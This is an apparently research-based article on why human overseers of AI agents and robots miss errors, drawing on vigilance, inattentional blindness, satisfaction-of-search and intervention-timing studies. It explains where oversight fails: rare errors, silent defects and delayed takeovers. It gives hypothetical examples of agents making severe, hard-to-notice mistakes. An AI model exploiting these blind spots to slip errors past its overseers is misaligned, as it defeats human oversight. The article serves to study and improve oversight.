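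The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been less familiar or harder to see. Still, if overseers behave similarly, an agent's one-off errors will be missing from intervention data even when its errors overall are frequent enough to keep people alert.

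### When rarity has the opposite effect

Rarity doesn't always make people more cautious, so a developer may not be able to predict the direction of the bias. In some experiments, people start to see more of something as it becomes rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had previously called not blue.

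The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. Neither warning participants that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to stay consistent stopped the shift. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became stricter about what counted as blue.

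In oversight, this would mean that a developer whose agent no longer deletes the wrong files starts to reject clumsy variable names. As the agent improved, the developer would count smaller problems as errors, and could label the same action "acceptable" in March and "error" in September. An overseer whose agent got worse might begin to accept things they used to reject.

Feedback on whether answers were right seems to explain much of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with 60 people and analysed data from 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in both cases the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, people became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they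 didn't. Their sensitivity barely changed in either case.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. With feedback, they can see their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare, so they tighten their standard.

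That explanation fits some results but not all. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, and those who got no feedback raised more false alarms when Ts were rare, as the explanation predicts. But Lyu and colleagues mention that fingerprint examiners became more cautious with feedback and did not shift without it. Caruso and colleagues report the same for people looking for cancerous blood cells. The radiologists in the breast cancer study also missed more cancers in the clinic, where nobody told them after each case whether they were right.

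The radiologists already knew that cancer is rare in screening. Perhaps feedback matters mainly because it teaches people how rare the targets are, and people who already know this don't need it. Recent experience with rare targets can also make people cautious. In the skin-lesion experiment in *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had judged a series with few targets and full feedback were more cautious about reporting targets in the next series too. An overseer who moves from a reliable agent to a worse one may also be too reluctant to intervene at first.

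Overseers of AI agents often find out whether an intervention was necessary, because they look into the problem or the agent explains what it was doing. When they don't intervene, they find out whether they should have only if damage surfaces later. They therefore learn much more about their false alarms than about their misses, which should make them more reluctant to intervene. This is a guess, as Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of incomplete feedback are unknown. Overseers seem more likely to widen what they count as an error when its boundary is vague, as it is for tone, style or ethics, and nobody ever settles who was right.

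### Complacency

So far we have assumed that the overseer looks at every action before deciding. When an agent is reliable, people may also look less. Researchers use the term complacency for checking an automated system so little that one misses failures one would otherwise have caught. Raja Parasuraman, who ran the 1979 listening experiment, reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey in 2010. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

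Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of different quality to help them assess résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with experience. Those with the worse AI, which was 75% accurate, stayed more alert and more critical.

Checking less often isn't always a mistake, however. Managers check trusted employees less often than new ones, and few people would call that complacent. Calling an overseer complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Deciding how often they should have checked requires the same information as setting the ideal criterion: how common errors are, how much harm they do and how much effort a check takes.

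When an overseer skips actions at random, the data look the same as when their attention lapses, because hits and false alarms fall by the same proportion in both cases. Growing caution instead reduces false alarms by a larger proportion than hits.

Both caution and complacency depend on how reliable people believe the agent to be, and this belief can be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which workers' misjudgment of an AI's ability changes how much effort they make, which affects whether a better AI leads to better results. In the signal detection example, an overseer who acts as though 0.2% of the agent's actions were errors, when the true figure is 2%, will catch about 87 of the 200 errors instead of 168. An overseer could easily make this mistake when a developer moves a well-tested agent to an unfamiliar kind of task.

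### Paying people to keep looking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, have modeled why it gets harder for employers to use pay to keep people checking an AI's work as the AI improves. According to Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed rises sharply when errors become rare.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a more general version. A worker receives the AI's output and chooses how much effort, e, to spend checking it. The employer can't observe the effort and pays according to whether the final output is correct. The AI's output is wrong with probability p, and more effort makes the worker more likely to catch the error. If the AI is right, effort doesn't change the result.

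Suppose a worker checking an AI's outputs chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability e, and bears an effort cost of e²/2. The employer pays R for each correct output. If the AI errs with probability p, the output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e), so effort adds pRe to the worker's expected pay, and the worker does best by choosing e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p, which is 25 when the AI errs 2% of the time and 250 when it errs 0.2% of the time. The effort costs the worker only 0.125 in both cases. Nearly all of the money pays for outputs that the AI would have got right anyway, and the employer can't recover it because the worker can't be fined in this model.

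Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected cost of sustaining effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, might slow the growth, but the cost still rises without limit as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Random spot checks don't help either, because checking an output that was right from the start can't show how carefully anyone read it. They propose planting errors and paying overseers for catching them.

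Given these costs, an employer might sensibly leave the AI unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Wharton lists both among the possible responses. It is less clear whether real employers face costs this steep, since the model assumes that people work only for money and know exactly how often the AI fails. Radiologists and engineers also care about doing their jobs well.

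Developers who take pride in their work still have to weigh the benefit of checking it against the effort. Even when no employer pays them per error, the expected benefit of checking their own coding agent shrinks as errors become rarer, while reading the code takes just as much effort. *When Thinking Pays Off*, a 2025 paper on AI advice, models this choice. In its model, people accept the AI's answer even when they would be more likely to get it right themselves, if the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort.

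### Why the intervention rate can overstate progress

Developers often want to use the intervention rate as a measure of how good an agent is. If overseers adjust to the agent, the measure changes along with the thing it is supposed to measure. The table below returns to the overseer with d′ = 2, watching 10,000 actions of the old agent and then of the improved one:

| Agent and criterion | Errors | Caught | Missed | False alarms | All interventions |
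|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, c = 0 | 200 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 1,723 |
| Improved agent, c = 0 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 1,583 | 1,600 |
| Improved agent, c = 1.16 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 153 | 162 |

If the overseer's criterion did not change, interventions would fall by only 7%, because most of them were false alarms, and the developer would badly underestimate a tenfold improvement. When the overseer adjusts the criterion, total interventions fall slightly faster than errors do, and confirmed errors fall much faster, by a factor of 19. The errors that the overseer misses, which do the harm, fall only by a factor of about three.

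The overseer has become much slower to intervene, but someone reviewing only the interventions might conclude that the overseer had become too quick, because the share that were justified drops from 10% to 5%.

An overseer's hit rate can also keep falling if they estimate how common errors are from the errors they catch. With the improved agent, they catch 44% of the errors and so estimate a prevalence of 0.09% instead of the true 0.2%. If they adjust their criterion to that estimate, their hit rate falls to 28%. That lowers their next estimate, and the hit rate falls to 21% and keeps falling. With the old agent, the same habit would do little damage, and the hit rate would settle at about 81%. An overseer who regularly learns about missed errors from users or later tests would also avoid this decline.

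This loop is an inference from the theory and from experiments in which researchers controlled the prevalence. If overseers respond to rarity as people judging the dots without feedback did, the bias is reversed. They find new things to object to, so interventions fall more slowly than errors and the agent looks worse than it is. Levari and colleagues similarly suggest that people may fail to notice progress on social problems because their standards have changed. A developer who has only the intervention rate cannot tell which bias is present.

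## Which kinds of error do overseers notice, and which do they pass?

Overseers tend to notice errors that interrupt the work or resemble the problem they were already looking for. An error can do either without being especially harmful, so the errors they miss aren't necessarily minor.

### Salience and severity

An error's salience is how strongly it draws attention, and its severity is how much harm it does if nobody corrects it. Agents can make errors with any combination of the two, as these invented examples show:

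| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Salient | A coding agent deletes a live database and the website goes down. | A kitchen robot drops a plastic cup. |
| Not salient | A coding agent writes a login check that still accepts cancelled passwords. | A delivery robot takes a slightly longer route than it needed to. |

In software, an obvious error can do less harm because people fix it sooner, so the errors that last long enough to do harm are more likely to be hard to notice. If a class-scheduling function returns nothing, it breaks the first time anyone uses it, and somebody usually repairs it before it does much damage. A function that fails only when one class ends exactly as the next begins may run for months before anyone fixes it.

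On the road, how noticeable a hazard is matches how serious it is more often, but not reliably. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people images of roads, taken from inside a vehicle, for 1.5 seconds each and asked whether each scene was safe to drive in. About 10% failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half failed to report an adult or child standing close beside it. The running child was probably in more danger, but missing the other person that often is still a poor result for people asked to judge safety.

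### Visible and silent defects

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues included obvious errors as well as the silent defects described earlier. Participants worked through two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, contained a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The visible defects were crude, such as a function that returned an empty list. They made the compulsory check fail, and a comment beside the result pointed out the problem. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

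Participants readily identified the visible defects, which they could hardly have missed because the code had to pass a check before they could hand it over. They resolved only 39% of the silent defects. Their average confidence was only slightly lower on the timetable task, whose defect was missed most often (4.1 out of 5), than on the refunds task, whose defect was missed least often (4.5).

Each silent defect appeared only with a particular kind of input. To expose the timetable defect, for example, a participant had to test two classes where one ended exactly when the other began. Generic checks rarely included such a case. One participant said they had assumed the code was correct because the checks passed. Another had copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. A third noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters,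 so they tested this, and the code failed.

Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The researchers also looked for outward signs that a participant was checking well. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Smart glasses recorded where people looked. Across all participants, the eyes paused less often in tasks where they resolved the defect (147 pauses a minute) than in tasks where they did not (167). Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, however, the difference was reversed. The researchers found nothing useful in the heart and breathing measurements.

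Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better than asking how confident they were. The same 16 people rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. This may be partly because finding a defect makes people feel thorough.

On average, a visible failure did not make people more careful afterwards, as participants caught about two in five silent defects whether these came before or after it. But the timing may matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each task, but they treat it as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. If it holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax again, and how likely they are to detect an error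 depends on what the agent did just before it.

Learning about their own misses may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions had fared, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks addressed the task's requirements. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

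### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss a large error in plain view. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts are any better at noticing unexpected things in their own field. 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths, and the last case had a picture of a gorilla inserted into it. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, yet 20 of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. So a record of where an overseer looked can't establish that they noticed what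 was there.

Radiologists can overlook findings that matter to a patient, as well as harmless ones like the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in seven chest scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues suggest that more radiologists missed the mass because it lay outside the chest wall, while they were searching inside it.

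Experience sometimes helps. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But the radiologists' years of experience did not predict whether they noticed the mass or the nodes.

Hults and colleagues also warn that much of the medical evidence does not strictly establish inattentional blindness. Radiologists know they should report unexpected problems, so they may already be giving them some attention, and anyone who spots one oddity may start looking for others. This matters less for intervention data than for psychology, because an error that the overseer misses goes unlabeled whatever the reason.

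What people are looking for can greatly affect whether they notice an object. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people to count how often either the black or the white squares on a screen bounced off the edges. During the critical trial, an extra black or white shape crossed the screen for five seconds. 29% of people failed to report the shape when it was the same color as the squares they were counting, compared with 87% when it was the same color as the squares they were ignoring. An overseer watching a coding agent for broken tests might similarly miss a line that sends customer data to the wrong place.

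People also notice more when they know exactly what to look for. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. They missed 3.6% of the specific targets and 36.6% of the category targets. An overseer told to stop "anything unsafe" is searching for a category, and will probably miss more than one watching for a named mistake.

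### Misses after a first find

Finding one error can make people more likely to miss another in the same material. Radiologists have worried about this for more than 50 years and called it satisfaction of search, on the theory that a reader who finds one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. Psychologists now prefer the neutral term subsequent search misses, as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) explain in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

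*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) asked 60 people without medical training to find faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. The key pictures came in three versions, with one easy face, one hard face, or both, and each participant saw only one version of each picture. People found 95% of the easy faces. They found 58% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48% when the picture also contained an easy one. Among 18 radiologists, the rate for hard faces fell from 69% to 50%. The hard faces were identical in both versions, so the easy face must have caused the difference.

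Stopping early seems to explain part of it. When the people without medical training missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one. Those who generally kept looking longer after a first find also missed fewer hard faces. Earlier research had found mixed evidence for early stopping and more support for two other explanations, that a first find directs people towards similar targets and that keeping it in mind uses up mental capacity.

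Some earlier studies exaggerated how much finding one target makes people miss another. Researchers usually took the trials in which people found the easy target first and calculated how often they went on to find the hard one. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show why this is misleading. Suppose people find a hard target, A, 65% of the time and an easy one, B, 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. They will find both in 0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5% of trials. If B comes first in four-fifths of these, they find B and then A in 46.8% of all trials, and B alone in 31.5%. The usual calculation gives 46.8/(46.8 + 31.5), or about 60%. The drop of five points from 65% arises only because the calculation discards the trials in which people found A first.

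When Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared from two of their own data sets but remained in one from another laboratory. It also remains in the forest experiments. After the correction, people were expected to find 55% of hard faces after finding an easy one, but they found 46%. Radiologists were expected to find 66% and found 47%. Intervention data would need the same correction if an analyst studied only the reviews in which the overseer caught the obvious error first.

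Someone reviewing an agent's code may behave similarly. Once a failed test has given them a reason to reject a change, they have less reason to read the rest of it. The agent then fixes the failure, the tests pass, and the reviewer may accept the change with a subtle error still in it. The same subtle error is thus more likely to go unnoticed in bad work than in good work. This is compatible with the brief increase in care that Dissanayake and colleagues observed after a visible failure, because their participants had moved on to a new task.

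### Correcting the wrong component

An overseer may notice a problem but correct the wrong part of the system. This is easy to do when several agents contribute to a result and their mistakes take time to show. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many of the player's five aircraft should defend the player's own carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and could override either adviser.

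Scores depended mainly on when players defended. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending several together as soon as the enemy arrived. When players attacked mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same approach to defence often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late. They did this much less often after a good game.

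If a developer treated these overrides as intervention data, the attack adviser would be corrected for losses it had done little to cause, while the defence adviser's damaging advice would go unmarked. The overseer's attention to the outcome would not have prevented these false alarms or misses.

The evidence that players changed the less important decision is stronger than the evidence that they blamed the wrong adviser. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did, and did not analyse the players' answers to questions about the advisers' mistakes. Players may have held back attackers after a heavy loss only because it felt prudent. The "best" defence was the one that scored highest in these games, so a better one may exist.

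### What a lower criterion can recover

Asking overseers to intervene on weaker suspicions helps them catch errors that made some impression on them. Nartker and colleagues found that people who fail to report an unexpected object are often being cautious. Their five experiments, with about 25,000 people, included groups who saw no extra object, to measure false alarms. In the last experiment, 71% of those shown an extra shape reported noticing something, as did 7% of those shown nothing. These rates give a sensitivity of d′ = 2.0 and a bias toward reporting nothing of c = 0.45.

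With a neutral criterion of c = 0, the model predicts that 84% would report the shape and false alarms would rise to 16%. That would eliminate a little under half of the misses. This prediction is probably optimistic, because people who denied noticing anything had little information about the shape. As a group, they identified its color and form only slightly better than chance (d′ of 0.12 and 0.23), and which side it had been on no better than chance.

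For some errors, the overseer has no evidence at all. A developer might never open the file that an agent has damaged, for example. The overseer's sensitivity to such errors is zero (d′ = 0). The table adds them to the obvious errors (d′ = 3) and subtle errors (d′ = 1) from the earlier example. It gives the share of each that draws an intervention as the overseer's line moves down towards the peak for acceptable actions:

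| Line's distance above the acceptable peak | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors without evidence | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 99.9% | 84% | 50% | 50% |

Lowering the line from 2 to 1 triples the number of subtle errors caught. The overseer also intervenes on more errors without evidence, but only at the same rate as on acceptable actions. These extra interventions are guesses, so an agent or monitor could learn nothing from them about what the errors look like.

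In most of the programming study's failures, no check had yet produced evidence of the defect, so greater suspicion alone could have helped mainly in the five where participants misread what was on the screen. If they had repaired all five, they would have resolved 46% of the silent defects instead of 39%. Suspicion might also lead people to read the code more closely or run another test, which could lead to many more repairs, so an overseer's willingness to investigate may matter more than their willingness to object.

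### Tolerated or unnoticed?

Overseers may be right to let many errors pass. Correcting every trivial flaw would waste their time, and a developer may want the agent to learn which flaws people don't mind. Radiologists face a similar choice about incidental findings, which are abnormalities they weren't asked to look for. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that many of these need no treatment, and that reporting them can cause needless worry and medical care. But radiologists can make this choice only about abnormalities they have seen.

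In the programming study, participants could have knowingly left a defect in place in at most four of the 43 failures, because in the rest they never recognised the defect. Most participants were also confident that their code met every requirement, which they would have had little reason to be if they had knowingly left a defect in it. In the forest experiments, participants were told to find every face, and an easy face beside a hard one did not make the hard one more trivial.

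People sometimes choose not to check. One programmer said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more in a serious one. In the earlier interviews, another AI user admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Skipping checks may be a sensible use of time, but people decide to do it based on the task, before seeing any particular error. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept the error.

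A developer could separate these cases by later showing overseers some of the errors they let pass, pointing out the flaw in each, and asking whether it needed correcting. If they say no, their silence was at least consistent with what they wanted. The developer shouldn't treat the silence as approval if they say yes. This is more informative than asking whether they noticed the error at the time, because people may have forgotten, and Nartker and colleagues' results suggest that some will say no when they are unsure. Hindsight can still distort the answers, since a flaw may seem more important once somebody has pointed it out.

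## At what moment do people step in?

The evidence suggests that people respond more to trouble that builds up over time than to a single bad action. An overseer may therefore intervene long after the agent went wrong, and may never intervene over a mistake that doesn't slow the work. The data records when the overseer intervened, so anyone who trains a robot on it has to assume something about the delay between the mistake and the intervention. A common assumption is that overseers react at once.

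### Reacting to a single bad action

Researchers in robot learning measure how good an action is by its value, Q(s, a). This is the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows a reference policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used values to simulate an overseer who steps in when the robot's action is clearly worse than the one the overseer would have chosen:

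P(intervene) = 0.95 if Q(s, overseer's action) − Q(s, robot's action) > δ

P(intervene) = 0.05 otherwise

Here δ is the smallest gap the overseer cares about, and 0.95 is a typical setting. In signal detection terms, this overseer has d′ = 3.3 for every error worse than δ, however hard it is to see. They are no more likely to step in for an error smaller than δ than for perfect behaviour. Luo and colleagues warn that the rule may not fully represent real people, so they also tested their training method with a human operator. The robot learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth. This shows that the method can work with a real overseer, but it doesn't show that the overseer followed the rule.

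The model in *MILE* adds the overseer's prediction of the robot and the effort of stepping in:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, own action) − expected Q(s, robot's predicted action) − effort)

The full model averages this over the actions the person might take. Suppose the overseer's own action is 1 unit better than the one they expect from the robot. They intervene 84% of the time if stepping in takes no effort, 50% if the effort is 1, and 16% if it is 2. Effort therefore works like a higher criterion. Trust has a similar effect. An overseer who expects the robot's action to be only 0.2 units worse than their own intervenes just 21% of the time when the effort is 1, even if the robot is about to do something much worse.

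In a test of the model, 10 people supervised a real robot arm as it fitted a block into a box. The model predicted their interventions better than both a neural network without a built-in theory of the overseer and a rule that always predicted no intervention. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model, *MILE*, estimates interventions from the current state alone and doesn't fully capture people who wait for the robot to fail in some recoverable way before they take over. It also assumes that people predict the robot accurately.

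### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* compared the assumption that people react immediately with human data. Eight supervisors watched a simulated robot arm learn three manipulation tasks and could take over with a 3D mouse, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored corrections using fully trained policies, which also let them estimate the value of any action or situation.

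People usually took over after the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. This lack of progress distinguished those moments from the ones when people didn't intervene. The value of the robot's action, compared with the best action available, was nearly the same in both cases.

Single actions may reveal so little because value in these tasks mostly reflects how many steps remain until success. If each remaining step lowers the value by 1%, one wasted step would be hard for anyone to notice, but ten in a row would lower the value by about 10%.

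The researchers turned this finding into a rule:

P(intervene) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

P(intervene) = β otherwise

V(s_t) is the value of the robot's situation at step t, assuming it acts as well as possible from then on. Under the rule, if this value has risen by less than δ (now a threshold for progress) over the last k steps, the overseer intervenes with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. The researchers set α and β based on how often participants intervened, and chose the same k and δ for all the people and tasks.

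They then tested the rule on human data that they had not used to fit it. The table compares it with a rule based on single actions and with random guessing at the true intervention rate. The first column follows from the other two and that rate:

| Prediction based on | Moments flagged | Interventions caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over several steps | 29% | 61% | 17.5% |
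| Value of the single action | 33% | 45% | 11.4% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 8% | 8.4% |

Progress was clearly the better guide, but more than four in five of the progress rule's flags were wrong. People often let a stalled robot carry on, and they made about two in five of their interventions when the rule did not flag a stall. The study's procedure may also have favoured the rule. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the result partly reflects their instructions.

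After a human correction, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for complete human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took the controls. Corrections may look worse than demonstrations partly because people take over a robot that is already in trouble but start a demonstration from a normal position. Either way, an intervention is better evidence that something was wrong than of what the right action would have been.

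The researchers also tested whether the progress rule could stand in for people when comparing training methods. Four participants supervised a robot on two tasks while it learned with each of six algorithms. The researchers ranked the algorithms by the robot's final success rate, then repeated the comparison with simulated overseers. The overseer that followed the progress rule reproduced the ranking from the human trials exactly, but the single-action and random overseers did not. For example, one algorithm that imitates corrections looked better with the single-action overseer.

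A perfect match in the ranking of six algorithms is unlikely to be luck, because only one of the 720 possible orders matches. But the ranking came from four people and could change with a different four. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences were or whether the simulated overseer stepped in at the same moments as the people. The rule may be good enough for choosing between algorithms, but the table shows that it predicts individual interventions poorly.

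### Late corrections

A larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), found that people often intervene close to the end of a task. In the study, 120 people corrected a real robot arm. In an hour-long session, each person watched the arm try 64 times to insert blocks into holes of matching shape and color, and could grab the arm at any time to guide it. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

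Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following routes planned in advance. Some routes led to a hole of the wrong color or to a spot slightly to one side of the right hole. In those attempts, the causal error was in the plan before the arm moved, so every correction came after it.

The researchers tried to predict the first correction in each attempt from seven features of the robot's motion:

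- how closely its direction matched a smooth, natural route to the goal
- how far it was from where such a route would take it next
- how directly it was heading for the goal
- how steady its direction was from one moment to the next
- how early its motion made the goal obvious
- how far it was from the goal
- how efficient its path was

A neural network given all seven features predicted corrections better than one given only efficiency, the usual assumption in earlier work. The researchers then left out one feature at a time and varied how late a correction could come and still count, from 70% of the way through the planned motion to the very end. No single feature dominated, but efficiency helped at every cut-off except the earliest, and heading directly for the goal helped at the 80% and 90% cut-offs. Steadiness of direction mattered only when the latest corrections were included.

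Leaving out distance to the goal improved the predictions at every cut-off except the latest. This seems to conflict with the finding about progress in *Q-OIL*, but the two robots went wrong in different ways. A robot that is still learning often gets stuck, while this arm moved smoothly towards the wrong place, so its distance from the goal would have shrunk for most of the route even when it was heading slightly to one side.

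Few people corrected the arm early. Wang and colleagues did not analyse cut-offs earlier than 70% because corrections before then made up only 6.5% of the data. They report that participants often waited until the end of the task. This may be because a small misalignment is hard to see until the block is above the hole. The pay may also have encouraged waiting, because participants thought they would earn a bonus for each successful attempt, however late they stepped in. Overseers who had to pay for wasted time or damage might not wait as long.

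### Where the delay comes from

Part of the delay comes from noticing the problem. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) explains that to stop a robot before it completes a mistake, a person has to work out what it is about to do and recognise that this doesn't match the goal. How long this takes depends on how obvious the problem is. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers in laboratory studies take over within about one to two seconds when automated steering fails without warning and the need to act is urgent and obvious.

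In their own experiment, a simulated car steered itself around a bend and then began to drift, quickly in some trials and barely at all in others. The more slowly the car drifted, the longer drivers took to react. In about 14% of trials, they did not take over before the trial ended, although some drifts were too slight to need a response. Listening for target letters, a mental task, also affected how quickly drivers responded.

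Even when an alarm alerts people to a problem, they also need time to decide what to do and reach for the controls. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of about 2.7 seconds between an alert and the driver taking control. Drivers have responded faster to some unannounced failures, probably because the experiments differed in other ways, such as whether drivers were already watching the road. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how long people take to notice a problem.

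A person may also notice each small deviation but not find it worth acting on until several have added up. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model an overseer who steps in when the sum of recent errors passes a threshold:

error(t − w) + … + error(t) > threshold

The overseer ignores anything more than w steps old. Suppose w is 30, so that the sum covers the current step and the 30 before it, and the robot makes an error of the same size at every step. The table shows when the overseer would intervene:

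| Error at each step | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| 0.1 | Step 11 | Step 21 |
| 0.05 | Step 21 | Never |
| 0.03 | Never | Never |

Raising the threshold makes no difference to the gross error, nearly doubles the delay for the moderate one, and removes one of the mild ones from the record. A more tolerant overseer therefore records fewer errors and marks some of them later. In this model, the smallest error never draws an intervention, however long it continues, because the overseer forgets old errors as fast as new ones arrive.

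Overseers sometimes see a problem and deliberately wait. While collecting data in a driving simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that the supervisor could sometimes see the car slowly going wrong but may have held back in case it recovered. At other times the supervisor failed to react in time, and sometimes they took control too late to prevent a crash.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience. The 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to, and the researchers then simulated what would have happened next. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed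 itself in that time.

Overall, the robot explored more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone, but there was no significant difference after interventions by novices. This doesn't establish that waiting caused the better results, because the experienced participants also chose better places to send the robot, and there were only five of them. Being allowed only one intervention may also have encouraged people to wait before using it.

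If people wait because they trust the robot to recover, they should intervene later as it improves. Zhu and colleagues build this into their experiments by raising the threshold as training goes on. But in an earlier analysis of the block-insertion data, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to correct a robot earlier when it seemed more competent, sometimes when it needed no help. A developer therefore can't assume that the delay will grow or stay the same as the agent improves.

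### From the causal error to the marked moment

The delays can add up, as in this invented example of a robot putting a mug on a drying rack:

| Time | What the robot does | What the overseer does | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Grips the mug too near the rim | Sees a normal grip | Silence |
| 3 s | Carries the mug, which starts to tilt | Doesn't notice the tilt | Silence |
| 5 s | Catches the handle on the rack | Notices the problem | Silence |
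| 6–9 s | Keeps pushing | Waits for it to come free | Silence |
| 10 s | Is still pushing | Takes the controls | Intervention |

If the robot takes ten actions a second, the intervention comes about 100 actions after the bad grip. A developer who treats the last action before the takeover as the error would label a push as wrong and the grip as fine. Going back two seconds wouldn't help, because the overseer spent the last five seconds noticing, waiting and acting. Going back ten seconds would include the grip, but also many actions that were reasonable once the robot was holding the mug badly. An agent trained on this data may learn to escape from the rack without learning to hold a mug.

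Suppose instead that the robot places the mug on the rack without trouble, but its grip leaves a hairline crack. The work never stalls, so the overseer sees no reason to step in. A less damaging error of this kind occurred in one of the tunnels used by Jiang and colleagues. The robot kept moving until late in the mission, then went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

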